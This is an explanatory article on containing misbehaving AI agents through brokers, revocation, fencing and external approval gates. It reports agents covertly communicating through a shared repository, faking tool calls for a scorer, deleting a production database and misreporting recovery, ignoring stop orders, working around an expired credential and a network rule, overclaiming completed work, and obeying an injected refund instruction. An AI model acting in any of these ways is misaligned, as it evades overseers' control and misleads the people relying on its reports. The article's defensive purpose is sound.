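# Containing misbehaving AI agents' access to tools, data stores and credentials

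## What it means to shut an agent out

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as database queries, payment orders and server commands. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code and handle accounts, often on systems that employees and other agents are using at the same time. An agent can go wrong because of ordinary faults, such as out-of-date information or a garbled reply from a tool, or because of an attack, such as instructions that an outsider has hidden in a document the agent reads. Its operators then need to remove its access. Exclusion is the state in which a resource, such as a database or ledger, accepts no further action from the agent. The cut-off is the whole operation of ending a misbehaving agent's access.

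Switching off an agent's program does not by itself shut the agent out. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from July 2026, when OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity evaluations with agents that should have had no contact with one another. The agents legitimately held credentials for a shared repository of software packages, and they turned it into a message board. OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the repository, but within two days newly started agents had built another board. About 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On this account, neither halting the experiments nor wiping the repository stopped new agents from communicating through a place they could all write to.

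### An invented case: the billing agent

In this invented, simplified case, agent A handles a company's billing and reads its customer database. It holds a reservation on the ledger (a recorded claim that gives one holder the use of a shared resource) so that nobody else posts entries while A is posting. At 00:45 it obtained a payment token valid for 60 minutes. It has started two sub-agents and delegated part of its own authority to each. It has also queued one payment with the payments service for 02:00.

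Agent B, which closes the month's accounts, is behaving well and waiting for the ledger. *LAP* (2026), a protocol for agents that operate laboratory instruments, covers a similar situation. An agent that requests an instrument another agent has reserved exclusively is refused, but it is told who holds the reservation and when it expires, so it can queue or back off.

At 01:00 A starts to send refunds to accounts that match no customer.

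### From a proposed call to an effect

The model inside A never directly accesses the ledger or the bank. In the usual arrangement, which Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes, an application gives the model a list of tools and the input format for each. The model responds with a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. The application runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation, and this repeats until the model responds without requesting a tool. For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic's own servers run the code, and the call has usually finished before the customer's application receives any record of it. An operator who refuses calls only inside the application would not stop these.

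A refund from A therefore takes three stages. The model writes a request with an account number and an amount. The surrounding software attaches the payment token and sends the request to the payments service, which checks the token and moves the money. Nothing happens outside A until that last stage, so a model that keeps proposing refunds does no harm if no service carries them out.

The token is a credential, which is anything a service accepts as proof that a caller may act. Passwords and keys are also credentials. The simplest kind is a fixed key, which works for anyone who has it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that the service receiving such a key cannot tell the intended agent from a compromised program that presents the same key.

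Checking a caller involves authentication, which establishes who is calling, and authorization, which decides what that caller may do. At 01:00 the caller is still A, so every identity check correctly succeeds. Authorization has to change, and a genuine credential only partly settles what A may do. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system that issues the credential reduces this to a general permission to send mail. If the agent then writes to Bob, the mail service can correctly validate the credential and still deliver a message that the user never allowed. The model's choice of a tool doesn't count as permission either. Surapani and colleagues treat the model's output as a proposal that the surrounding system must still authorize.

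Zhou and Zhang distinguish a permission, which covers one specific operation, from authority, which is the scope of what a caller may reach and bring about. For cutting off an agent, it is more useful to define authority a little more broadly, as every effect the caller can bring about with the permissions and credentials it holds, whether or not anyone intended it. These effects can go beyond what any single check reveals. In another of their examples, an agent allowed to buy one item delegates the task to two purchasing agents, each with a limit of one. Both stay within their limits, but together they buy two items. The first agent's authority therefore also includes whatever its two sub-agents can do with what it gave them.

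### Brokers and complete mediation

Every action an agent takes must go through a broker, a program outside the agent that can refuse the action. The runtime under Zhan and colleagues' system has a broker on each machine. Its agents never hold the credentials for the devices they control. They send each action to the broker, which checks it against the agent's permissions and records it. Separate controls let an operator put a reversible hold on a task, on its outgoing actions or on a single queued message, or permanently revoke a grant or a credential.

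*LeaseGuard* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that a broker achieves more than instructions do. It tested agents in 60 scenarios where they could finish a new task by wrecking a healthy one that depended on the same file, lock or other resource. When only the prompt asked the agent to preserve existing work, it displaced the other task without permission in 73.3 per cent of the conflict cases. With a broker that looked up who held the resource before anything ran, the figure fell to zero, and the agents still completed 91.7 per cent of their assigned tasks. The tests used two small models and synthetic scenarios, so the figures may not carry over to stronger agents. The design also separates permission to write to a resource from authority to push out whoever holds it, which matters for A and B's access to the ledger.

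A broker gives little protection if the agent can go around it. Zhu and colleagues concede that a command sent straight to a privileged shell would bypass theirs. Complete mediation is the condition that every route to a protected resource passes through the check. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the classic statement of it in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Its opening part, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, requires a system to check every access to every object for authority, including during recovery, shutdown and maintenance.

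Two consequences drawn there apply directly to cutting off an agent. The system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. An early version of the *LeaseGuard* broker accepted a matching task name as proof of ownership, so a forged name got through. The system must also update any stored result of an earlier check. If the customer database looked up A's permission at 00:50 and keeps the answer for an hour, a change at 01:00 has no effect there until 01:50.

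### Five operations that people call stopping

Cancellation is a request that a running task stop, and the work may continue if the task or its software does not honour it. The Model Context Protocol is a standard for connecting models to tools. Under its rules in *Cancellation* (2026), a server that receives a cancellation notice should stop work, but it may ignore the notice if the work has finished or cannot be cancelled. The notice may also arrive too late to matter. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested cancellation in six open-source agent frameworks, the software kits for building agents. The tests used minimal programs, with no model in them, that logged exactly when each side effect occurred. When a tool ran in its own thread, which is a common arrangement, side effects occurred after the run appeared cancelled to the caller. Some frameworks also reported a timeout but let the side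 effect complete afterwards, while one did not allow a timeout to be set on a tool it could not interrupt. The tests establish that the failure exists and how it arises, but not how often it happens in use.

Ending a process is more reliable, because the operating system can do it without the program's cooperation. But it doesn't remove anything the program has already started or stored elsewhere. In A's case, two sub-agents, a job at the payments service and any copy of the token outside the process would remain.

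Revocation is the withdrawal of a permission or credential by whoever issued it. It can leave in place what the credential has already set in motion. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, list other credentials derived from the revoked one, permissions that services have cached, work that services have already accepted, and effects that never depended on that credential. *Basic Principles of Information Protection* raises a further problem, which arises when an owner revokes access to a file while someone is using it. Letting the user finish may be unacceptable, but immediate withdrawal may cause severe disruption.

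The one advantage of letting a credential expire is that nobody has to act, so the limit holds even if the operator has lost contact with the agent. But at 01:00 A's token has 45 minutes left. A can keep using it until it expires, and can continue afterward if the issuer still gives it a fresh token. Expiry at 01:45 also may not stop the payment at 02:00. Zhu and Wang note that a service may check the token when it prepares an operation but not when it commits it. A payments service built that way would make the payment even though the token had expired 15 minutes earlier.

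Finally, the resource itself can refuse the caller. Fencing means making the resource refuse a suspect or former holder without that holder's cooperation. A fenced ledger rejects A's entries even if A is still running and still treats the reservation as its own. Fencing does not cover anything the resource accepted before it was fenced, or any resource without a fence. Zhu and Wang compared these measures in a small test suite. In two runs that relied on cancellation alone, and one that retired the authority only at its source, the resource accepted an effect that the agent had scheduled earlier. In two runs that also fenced the resource, it rejected the same kind of effect. The suite has 17 cases and uses no real provider, so its results confirm the logic but are weak evidence of how commercial services behave.

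### What has to change before A is out

An operator could easily carry out several of these operations, see each one succeed and still have a payment go out at 02:00. Zhu and Wang construct a nearly identical case, in which an agent's work leaves a message in a durable queue and a reservation at a provider. The controller receives a successful cancellation response, revokes the agent's token and sees the local process exit. All three observations are accurate, but the queue has already accepted the message, and a worker on another machine can still turn the reservation into a real effect.

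For A, the list at 01:00 looks like this.

| What A has | What has to change | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| A running process | The process ends, and no scheduler starts it again | Whoever runs the machine |
| A registered identity | The identity system suspends it and gives it no new credentials | Identity administrator |
| Read access to the customer database | The database refuses new queries, closes A's open connections and discards any remembered permission | Database administrator |
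| A payment token with 45 minutes left | The issuer revokes it, and the payments service stops accepting it | Token issuer and payments service |
| The reservation on the ledger | The reservation ends and the ledger refuses A's writes before B gets its turn | Reservation service and ledger |
| Two sub-agents | Each loses the access it got from A, and so does anything it has started | Whoever runs them, and each issuer |
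| A payment queued for 02:00 | The payments service deletes the order or refuses it when it falls due | Payments service |
| Refunds sent but not yet confirmed | Someone establishes whether each went through, and stops those still pending | Payments service |

Suspending A's identity is different from deleting it. Surapani and colleagues keep suspended and retired as separate states, and warn against confusing revocation with deletion, because the audit records have to survive. The ledger row needs both its parts because a reservation can lapse while its holder carries on, as Zhu and colleagues found when a healthy task missed a renewal. A sub-agent may also work for B under a separate grant. Shutting it down would then stop legitimate work, while leaving it as it is might let it keep using A's authority. Zhu and Wang would let such a worker continue only after a fresh authorization that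 does not depend on A.

The table is complete only because the case is invented. A real operator has to find out what belongs in the left-hand column, and a list of issued credentials covers only part of it. Surapani and colleagues recommend an inventory that also records which tools an agent can call, which data sources can influence it, which sub-agents it can create and who is responsible for it.

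The table does not cover everything A has done. Shutting A out does not take back customer records it has read or money that has left the account. It also does not undo what other agents have already done with A's output, or stop them from acting on it next. Zhan and colleagues measured this in a smart-home service where a planning agent issued a faulty schedule. When they blocked the schedule before the household assistant had read it, no faulty lamp commands went out. When they blocked it 15 seconds after the assistant had begun work, 13 went out per run, the same number as with no intervention. Similarly, if B closes the month's accounts using a wrong total from A's last ledger entry, cutting A off at 01:00 will not correct them.

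## Why an agent's word that it has stopped is not evidence

Asking A would be the quickest way to find out what it still holds. Suppose the operator tells A at 01:02 to stop and give up its access, and A replies with four statements: "I have stopped", "I released the ledger", "I deleted the payment token" and "The last refund failed".

Each statement could be true in a narrow sense and still leave access open. "I have stopped" may refer only to A's own process. "I released the ledger" may mean that A sent a release request, which the reservation service might never have received. Deleting the token removes only A's copy of it. "The last refund failed" may mean only that A's request timed out, and in Khan's tests a timeout did not always prevent the action.

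The statements may also be plainly false. Or A may not answer at all, which is the older problem and the better understood one.

### A silent agent may still be able to act

In a distributed system, where several computers cooperate over a network, a crashed machine looks the same from outside as a slow one. If a monitor allows 30 seconds for a reply, it receives nothing by the deadline whether the machine has crashed or is running but needs 31 seconds. Any rule that declares the crashed machine dead therefore also declares the slow one dead. With a longer deadline, the same error occurs whenever a running machine's reply takes longer than that deadline. Silence would prove a crash only if the operator knew the longest time a message can take and the longest time a running machine can pause.

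Kleppmann (2016), in *How to do distributed locking*, calls a timeout used in this way "just a guess". He describes a program that takes a lease on a file, a reservation that ends at a set time unless the holder renews it. The program then freezes while the system clears unused memory. The lease runs out and a second program takes over the file. The first program then resumes without detecting that its lease has expired, and writes to the file. Checking the clock just before writing doesn't help, because the freeze can fall between the check and the write. A request sent before the lease expires can also arrive after it has expired. Kleppmann cites an incident at the code-hosting site GitHub in which network messages were delayed for about 90 seconds.

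A 1985 proof by Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, which Kleppmann cites, shows that no deterministic procedure can guarantee that a group of machines will reach agreement if messages can take arbitrarily long and even one machine may crash. Software that manages groups of servers therefore cuts an unresponsive server's power or blocks it from shared storage without first establishing whether it has failed.

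If agent A is silent at 01:02, it may have crashed, or it may be waiting for a slow response from the model or a tool call that takes an hour. It may also be sending refunds without replying to the operator, because the operator's chat and the payments service are separate channels. The operator therefore has to assume that a silent agent can still act.

Kleppmann's frozen program writes when it shouldn't, but it never claims to have stopped. An agent can make that claim, because a language model can reply fluently to any question about its own conduct, even one on which it has no information. If A sends the message "I have stopped", this establishes only that A was still running when it sent it. Distributed-systems theory classes the sending of false messages as a Byzantine fault. The usual defence is to have several machines hold the same information and outvote the faulty one. That defence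 fails for A's statements about itself, because there is no second copy of A to disagree.

### Four ways a report can be false

An agent may be acting on outdated information. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a worker that was never notified that a second worker had taken over its job. The first worker behaves correctly given the information it has, but its changes are still unsafe. Agents can also lose information they once had. A model works from a limited amount of text, so in a long task the surrounding software compresses the earlier part of the conversation. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a survey of threats to an agent program that people can run on their own computers, warns that this compression can discard safety constraints. An agent that has lost those constraints could truthfully report that it has followed every instruction it still has.

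A mistaken agent has access to the information it needs but misreads it or never checks it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of an airline's AI agent that tells a customer it has refunded $686 to their card, when the airline's database has no record of a refund.

A hijacked agent follows instructions that an outsider has planted in something it reads or uses. *Red-Teaming Agent Execution Contexts* (2026) reports a test in which OpenClaw ran a style-checking tool that contained hidden code. The tool wrote secrets into the report file, while the agent returned a plausible summary of the text's readability. In another test, a doctored workspace changed what the agent did during a server health check, but the agent's reply still looked like an ordinary health report.

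Finally, an agent may be deceiving, that is, giving a false report because of its effect on whoever reads it. The clearest evidence comes from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) relays findings by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Some of the agents expected a scoring program to inspect the records of their work and tried out ways of tampering with those records. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

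It is often impossible to distinguish deception from error by behaviour alone. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), which tested agents that move about and handle objects, recorded reports of success from agents that had made no progress at all. The agents may have misjudged the situation or reported success as a default way to end the task, and the test could not distinguish between the two. An operator dealing with A at 01:02 has the same problem, so it is more practical to ask what A could fake under each fault than whether A is lying or mistaken.

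| Fault | What has happened | What the agent can fake | What it cannot fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of date | A relies on information that used to be right, or has lost an instruction | A sincere claim to a reservation or permission that has since ended | Being the current holder, where the resource itself checks who that is |
| Mistaken | A misreads a result or never checks it | Success, failure or compliance, in anything it writes | A service's own record of a request that the service never received |
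| Hijacked | An outsider's text or tool is steering A | A normal-looking report, and valid requests under A's real identity | Permissions that A does not have, and entries in logs that A cannot write to |
| Deceiving | A gives whatever report helps it to continue | Several consistent answers, a spell of good behaviour, and any transcript, file or log that it can edit | Records and refusals at a service or issuer that A has no power to alter |

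The right-hand column depends on A's access and would hold however dishonest A was. If A had administrator rights over the payments service, it could fake that service's log too. In the hijacked row, good logs would correctly attribute the refunds to A, but they would not show whose instructions A was following.

An operator who does not know which fault applies should judge A's statements as if A were deceiving. This requires a few extra lookups if A was only mistaken. The cause matters later, when someone has to repair the agent.

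### Two documented cases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI coding agent from Replit. The agent deleted his live production database during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent, when questioned, admitted to running unauthorized commands and to "panicking" when its queries came back empty.

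The agent also wrongly said that the data could not be recovered. In posts dated 18 July and reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that it had told him a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Vanlightly, a software engineer who writes about such failures, recounts that Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and recovered his data. The Stack noted that Replit's quick-start guide said rollback covered database changes, so Lemkin had a way to check the claim. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion, but the account of what the agent said about recovery comes from Lemkin.

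The agent's claim about rollback was too pessimistic. An operator who doubted only the agent's good news would have given up on data that was still there. The agent's confession doesn't explain the deletion either. "Panicking" is the same model's description after the event, and it needs as much support as the claim about rollback.

The second case is from 23 February 2026. Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, had asked OpenClaw to suggest emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved, but it began deleting them. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, reproduced her posts and described her screenshot of the exchange. At 6:00 pm she asked what the agent was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, then to stop, then to stop again in capital letters, but it kept issuing deletion commands. Yue wrote that she could not stop it from her phone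 and had to run to the computer it was working on.

Yue said her real inbox was much larger than the one she had practised on. Its size, she said, triggered compaction, the compression of earlier conversation, which removed her instruction to wait. That would explain why the agent didn't wait, but not why her later messages failed to stop it, since they were new. PC Gamer quoted another user's suggestion that the single word "stop" aborts a task, and that a user has to repeat it if several tasks are waiting. If that is right, Yue's longer messages may have reached the model as conversation without triggering the program's cancel command.

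According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, killing every process on the machine finally stopped the agent. The agent later acknowledged breaking the director's instruction and promised not to do it again. That promise does not bind the program. If it exists only as text in the conversation, the next compaction can remove it, as the last one removed her instruction.

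### How often agents misreport their work

Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench to test agents on a task that is feasible but may be long. They asked twelve models to review every file in a collection, such as the code of a billing service or a set of mathematical proofs, and to state how they had scoped the review. The files fit within each model's text limit, and the prompts did not pressure the agents to mislead. A program then checked the transcript to see which files the agent had opened, using a lenient standard that counted a file as opened if the agent had read a single distinctive line.

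In 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 52.8 per cent of those incomplete runs, it explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5 per cent it did not mention the gap. The agent's report was therefore misleading in about 55 per cent of all runs. Among incomplete runs, the share with misleading reports ranged from 59.0 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2 per cent for GPT-5.6-luna, and more capable models in the same family did no better. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2 per cent of the defects the researchers planted, against 32.4 per cent for agents that had opened every file.

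These rates come from only five demanding scenarios, which Smyth and colleagues made large and scattered because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They suggest that training may reward an agent for appearing to finish, but they did not test this. They also note that OpenAI had earlier trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came later and still gave misleading reports in 93.6 per cent of their incomplete runs.

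When the researchers required six of the models to delegate part of the review, the agents opened more files. But when a review was still incomplete, the agents failed to disclose this in 83 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model. An agent may also pass on a sub-agent's false statement. Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation for Claude Opus 5 that the model can do this without checking the statement. A's assurance that its sub-agents have stopped is therefore weaker than its assurance about itself.

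Advani compared agents' claims with the final state of a database. In simulated customer service for an airline and a retailer, agents claimed success in 45 to 48 per cent of failed runs. Most runs did not fail, so false claims of success made up about 6 per cent of all 9,876 runs, which also included telecom support. In telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result, only 3 per cent of failures ended in a false claim. Advani hypothesises that independent checking discourages false reports, but the evidence rests on 15 cases in a single setting. In a separate test of coding agents built on older models, agents claimed success in 75.8 per cent of the failures where they declared an outcome.

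Agents can also report less progress than they have made. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) required agents to end each message to a customer with a label for the stage they had reached, and determined the correct label by replaying the conversation and reading the state of the system. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right at least 87 per cent of the time before acting and after finishing. In between, when they had changed something but still had work to do, they were right only 5.8 to 11.5 per cent of the time. For the five systems that did worst at this middle stage, 82 to 90 per cent of the wrong labels named a stage before any action. An operator who relied on such a label would believe that the agent had not yet changed anything.

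GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, labelled the middle stage correctly every time once the researchers had removed some formatting around its answers. It labelled the completion stage correctly only 48.1 per cent of the time, and when it was wrong, it described finished work as unfinished. If A made that error about a refund, someone might send the refund again.

Laboratory tests don't show how much this matters in ordinary use. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.58 per cent of these episodes, the agent had reported its own work inaccurately. In more than a quarter of the inaccurate reports, the agent had also broken an explicit instruction, typically while reporting that it had met the developer's condition.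 Problems of all kinds became less frequent over the period, but inaccurate reports grew as a share of them. The count includes only problems that developers noticed and objected to, so it omits false reports that they believed.

None of these studies was designed to measure false claims of having stopped or given up access, and they give no rate for A's four statements. They do show that current agents often misdescribe their own actions when nobody is attacking them and they have no evident reason to lie.

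Asking a second model to read the transcript is a poor remedy. Advani tested five models as judges, with several kinds of prompt. None scored above 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They did this poorly even when given the full task specification, because they tended to accept confident closing language as a sign of success. A simple statistical classifier that counted words and phrases scored about 0.83. When it flagged a tenth of the runs for human review, it caught 72 per cent of the false successes, but half of the runs it flagged were false alarms.

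### Records that can replace the report

For each of A's statements, a record exists somewhere that A did not write.

| A's statement | Record to check | What the record leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "I have stopped" | Each service's log of the requests it has accepted from A | Requests still on their way, and work queued for later |
| "I released the ledger" | The reservation service's entry for the current holder | Whether the ledger itself would still accept A's entries |
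| "I deleted the payment token" | The issuer's record that it has revoked the token | Whether the payments service has stopped accepting it |
| "The last refund failed" | The payments service's own entry for that refund | A second attempt under another reference number |

A record is better evidence than the agent's word only if the agent cannot edit it. An agent that can write to the file could add faked tool calls like those in the Hugging Face transcripts. A transcript written by the surrounding software is more useful than the agent's summary of it, and Smyth and colleagues needed one to measure overclaiming. But the transcript shows what the agent asked a service to do, which may differ from what the service did.

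Logs also describe the past. If the payments service has accepted nothing from agent A since 01:02, A may have stopped, or it may be waiting for a slow tool. Only the service's refusal to accept A's requests can block what A might send next, so whose requests the service would accept now matters more than whether its log is quiet.

Jarmak builds this distinction into how a system tracks its work. A worker's own report can move a job only as far as "outcome ready", and the job counts as complete when the system has independent evidence of the result. An operator could treat A's statements the same way. If A said "I released the ledger", the operator would mark the ledger as ready for checking and keep it on the list.

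An agent's self-report is still useful as a lead. If A mentions the payment due at 02:00, the operator can look up that order, which an inventory of credentials would not have shown. If A says it holds no other tokens, the operator still cannot rule them out, because an agent that was deceptive or had out-of-date information would say the same. Leads can also be false. A might name B as the source of the refunds, and an operator who acted on that without checking would shut out the agent that was behaving well. Questioning A should not delay containment either. An operator who can already block A's payments should do so before asking what else it has started.

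## Should the agent or its environment enforce exclusion?

To block A's payments, the operator needs a check that will refuse the next refund. The operator can put this check in any of five places between the model and the bank: A's instructions, the framework that runs A, a broker between A and the payments service, the operating system or network, or the payments service itself. These places differ in how much information about a refund is available to the check and in how easily A could bypass it.

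### Five places to refuse a refund

The easiest measure is to add a line to A's instructions forbidding refunds. Such a rule can refer to anything in the conversation, including A's reason for sending the money. But it works only if the model still has the rule in its context and applies it. Microsoft describes a failure of this kind in its Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. The agent had instructions to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. On one run, the logging service became unavailable after the third check. The agent matched the situation to an earlier one in which a shutdown had been safe, and shut the machine down anyway. The *LeaseGuard* tests of agents restrained only by a prompt also suggest that such rules can fail.

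The framework can pause a run for approval, and it applies its rules to every tool call it carries out, whatever the model writes. But in Microsoft's first design, the framework ran on the same machine as code that the agent had written. When the agent's short-lived GitHub token expired during an early test, the agent read the framework's source code, rebuilt the login procedure, prompted a researcher to complete the login and saved the new tokens for reuse. Microsoft concluded that better checks inside the framework would not have fixed this weakness, because an agent that can run code on the same machine as a check can also modify, stop or bypass that check.

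A broker runs outside both the model and the framework, so A cannot edit the broker's rules. The broker can also compare requests from several agents, which a framework running a single agent cannot do.

The operating system and the network can restrict an agent's processes, files and connections. Microsoft's agent once had to interpret a test screenshot but had no tool for reading images, so it sent the image to a free text-recognition service on the public internet. The prompt prohibited this, but the network allowed the connection. Microsoft has since moved the agent's code into a separate virtual machine that blocks outgoing connections by default, so the agent can still attempt the upload but the connection fails. These controls are coarse. A network rule can cut A off from the payments service, but it cannot distinguish a valid refund from an invalid one sent to the same address. Zhou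 and Zhang note that systems which intercept web requests or confine processes cover routes that a framework's checks may miss. The precision of these systems depends on how well a policy can be translated into rules about the requests and objects they control.

The payments service receives every refund request, whichever route it took, and holds the account's current state. It has no access to the conversation behind the request. If several agents share one key, it also cannot refuse agent A without refusing the others.

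| Where the check sits | Information it has | What it relies on | Faults it withstands |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's instructions | The conversation, including A's stated reasons | A model that keeps the rule in context and follows it | None reliably |
| The framework | Each tool call it runs, with its arguments and history | A sound scheduler, and an agent that cannot alter or bypass the framework | Out of date and mistaken; hijacked and deceiving only if A cannot run code beside it |
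| A broker | Requests from every agent that uses it | No other route to the service, and correct identities and rules | All four, on the routes it covers |
| The operating system or network | Processes, files and destinations, but seldom the purpose of a request | A correct configuration and an uncompromised operating system | All four, for whatever it blocks outright |
| The payments service | Every refund that arrives, and the state of the account | A way to tell A from other callers, and prompt notice that A is out | All four, for that service only |

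In the last column, a check withstands a fault if A cannot send a refund after the operator orders its exclusion. The check might not detect the fault itself. Until the order, a hijacked A sends valid requests under its own identity, and a broker with no rule against them lets them through.

### The argument for an outside check

The argument for relying on the environment is that exclusion has to hold even when the agent does not cooperate, and a check on the agent's side depends on its cooperation. If both premises are true, the check that determines whether the agent can act has to be outside the agent.

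Exclusion, by definition, must hold without the agent's cooperation. If the payments service would still accept a refund from A, then A still has access, even if it never sends one. One objection is that most misbehaving agents would stop when asked. ETN, a Finnish technology news site, reports that the security company Check Point considers hijacking far less common than agents pursuing a task too single-mindedly and using a tool or data source that they shouldn't. An agent of the second kind might well obey an order to stop.

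But cooperation takes ability as well as willingness. Kleppmann's frozen program could not have obeyed any order, and Yue's email agent kept deleting emails after she told it to stop. The operator also doesn't know at 01:02 which kind of fault A has. The objection does narrow the premise, because an operator who only wants A to correct its next refund can ask it to and does not need exclusion.

A check on the agent's side, such as a rule in the prompt, plainly depends on the agent's cooperation. Cancellation in agent protocols also depends on it, by design.

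### Why cancellation depends on the task

Cooperative cancellation relies on the task to stop itself. A server that receives the Model Context Protocol's cancellation notice sends no confirmation. In Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol through which agents from different organisations pass tasks to one another, the remote agent replies to a cancellation request. It tries to stop the task, then returns the task's new status or an error saying that the task cannot be cancelled. This is more useful than no reply, but the remote agent is still reporting on its own work.

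There are good reasons for the design. A caller usually has no control over another organisation's machines, so it can only send a request. The work may also be past the point where anyone can stop it. And killing a task at an arbitrary moment can leave shared data half changed. The Java programming language deprecated its command for forcibly stopping a thread because it released the thread's locks at once, exposing data that the thread had not finished updating. A task that stops itself can first finish or undo its current step and release any resources it holds.

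Khan found that cooperation can depend on small details of the code. Temporal, a system for running long jobs reliably, delivers a cancellation to a running task only when the task reports its progress. In Khan's test, a task that reported progress stopped before acting, but the same task without progress reports acted after the caller had seen the cancellation. The programming language also mattered, as code that stopped cleanly in Python carried on in JavaScript, which cannot interrupt that kind of pending operation.

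### Watchdog timers

A check's physical location is a poor guide to whether it depends on the agent's cooperation. A watchdog timer, for example, is a counter that a program must reset at regular intervals, usually in separate hardware on the same machine. If the program freezes, the counter runs out and the hardware restarts the machine without the program's help. A better test is whether the agent can alter the check, avoid it or keep it from acting.

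An ordinary watchdog timer would not stop A, because it catches programs that freeze, and A can keep resetting the timer while it sends refunds. The resets would have to come from something A does not control, such as a monitoring program that renews A's permission every minute until the operator tells the monitoring program to stop.

Khan built a related safeguard for actions awaiting approval. If nobody decides within a set time (half a second in the test), a separate program rejects the action. A later approval could not reverse the rejection. If that program crashes, the action stays on hold, so the crash delays the action but does not let it through.

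The agent must therefore not be able to change, avoid or delay the check that decides its access. This rules out the prompt but allows some checks on the same machine. It is unclear whether the framework qualifies, and Khan's main experiments showed that it can fail even when nobody is attacking it.

### Approval pauses that let actions through

The cancellation and timeout failures described earlier come from a wider test of whether frameworks' stop controls do what their names suggest. Khan set out four guarantees that an operator would expect:

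- While a run waits for approval, no controlled action takes effect.
- An action that the operator rejects never takes effect.
- When the run resumes, each action takes effect at most once.
- After the caller sees a cancellation or timeout, nothing further from that run takes effect.

The six frameworks were LangGraph for Python, its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. CrewAI requests human feedback only after a tool has run, so it has no approval pause to test. Each of the other five held the action that needed approval, but let another action running in parallel take effect while the operator was deciding. A rejection could not then recall an email or payment that had already gone out.

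Both versions of LangGraph repeated completed actions after a pause, but three frameworks that keep a record of finished work did not. Framework developers can therefore avoid at least some of these failures.

Khan tested whether live models would trigger the failure by connecting four of them to LangGraph and running each on three tasks, 100 times per task. An action took effect during the pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs. The rate ranged from none of 300 runs for a DeepSeek model to 133 of 300 for GPT-4o. In every run where a model issued the relevant actions together, one of them took effect before the framework allowed the operator to reply, so a faster decision would not have helped.

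The same thing happened when the harmful action came from an attacker. Khan put a false instruction to issue a refund into a support ticket and gave the ticket to four models. In 121 of 400 runs the model requested the refund alongside other actions, and in all 121 the framework carried out the refund during the pause meant to let an operator reject it.

The figure of 215 does not show how often the failure happens in everyday use, because Khan chose the three tasks for their tendency to produce it, and some of the models, such as GPT-4o, are now old. On a customer-service benchmark that Khan did not write, two models mostly took consequential actions one at a time, though GPT-4o batched two or more in 9 of 52 cases. Khan also collected thirteen public reports of frameworks that mishandled pauses, repeated work or failed to cancel. None describes an action that went through while someone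 was deciding whether to allow it, but an operator might never notice that, so the absence of reports is weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

### An external gate and what it costs

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that each tool asks before it acts. The request names the run and the action, and the name of the action stays the same if the framework repeats it. The gate then works through a fixed series of checks:

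1. If the operator has cancelled the run, the gate refuses.
2. If it has already released this action once, it refuses the repeat.
3. If the operator has rejected the action, it refuses.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds the action until somebody decides.
5. Otherwise it releases the action.

Cancellation no longer depends on the running task. If the operator cancelled A's run at 01:02, the gate would refuse a refund request from that run at 01:05, even if A's process had never registered the cancellation. The gate would block only that run, so the operator would also have to keep A from starting another.

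Khan repeated the 1,200 live runs with the gate in place, and no action took effect during a pause, either in those runs or in the 400 runs with the false refund instruction. Khan also ran 20 customer-service conversations with automatic approval to check that the gate did not disrupt legitimate work. The gate released all 20 changes the agent requested. It added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each, in conversations that typically lasted more than half a minute. Saving each decision to disk before answering, which protects the gate's records if it crashes, takes roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds.

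Connecting a tool to the gate takes 22 lines of Python, but finding every tool that needs connecting is a larger job. A tool that cannot reach the gate must refuse to act, so a gate failure halts everybody's work. The gate can also contain faults. Testing during development found one that could have released the same action twice, and formal checking found another. Khan, who built and tested the gate, fixed both faults and proved key properties of a model of its core logic, though not of every component around it.

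All of these results depend on complete mediation. In its simplest form, the gate is outside the agent but relies on the tool inside to request permission before performing the action itself. A tool that nobody connected to the gate acts without permission, and a compromised tool could do the same. On Linux, Khan closed the network routes by allowing a tool's process to connect only to the gate. An unconnected tool then produces an error the first time somebody uses it, instead of acting unchecked. The confined process cannot reach the payments service either, so a credential broker or another program outside it has to send the payment after the gate releases it.

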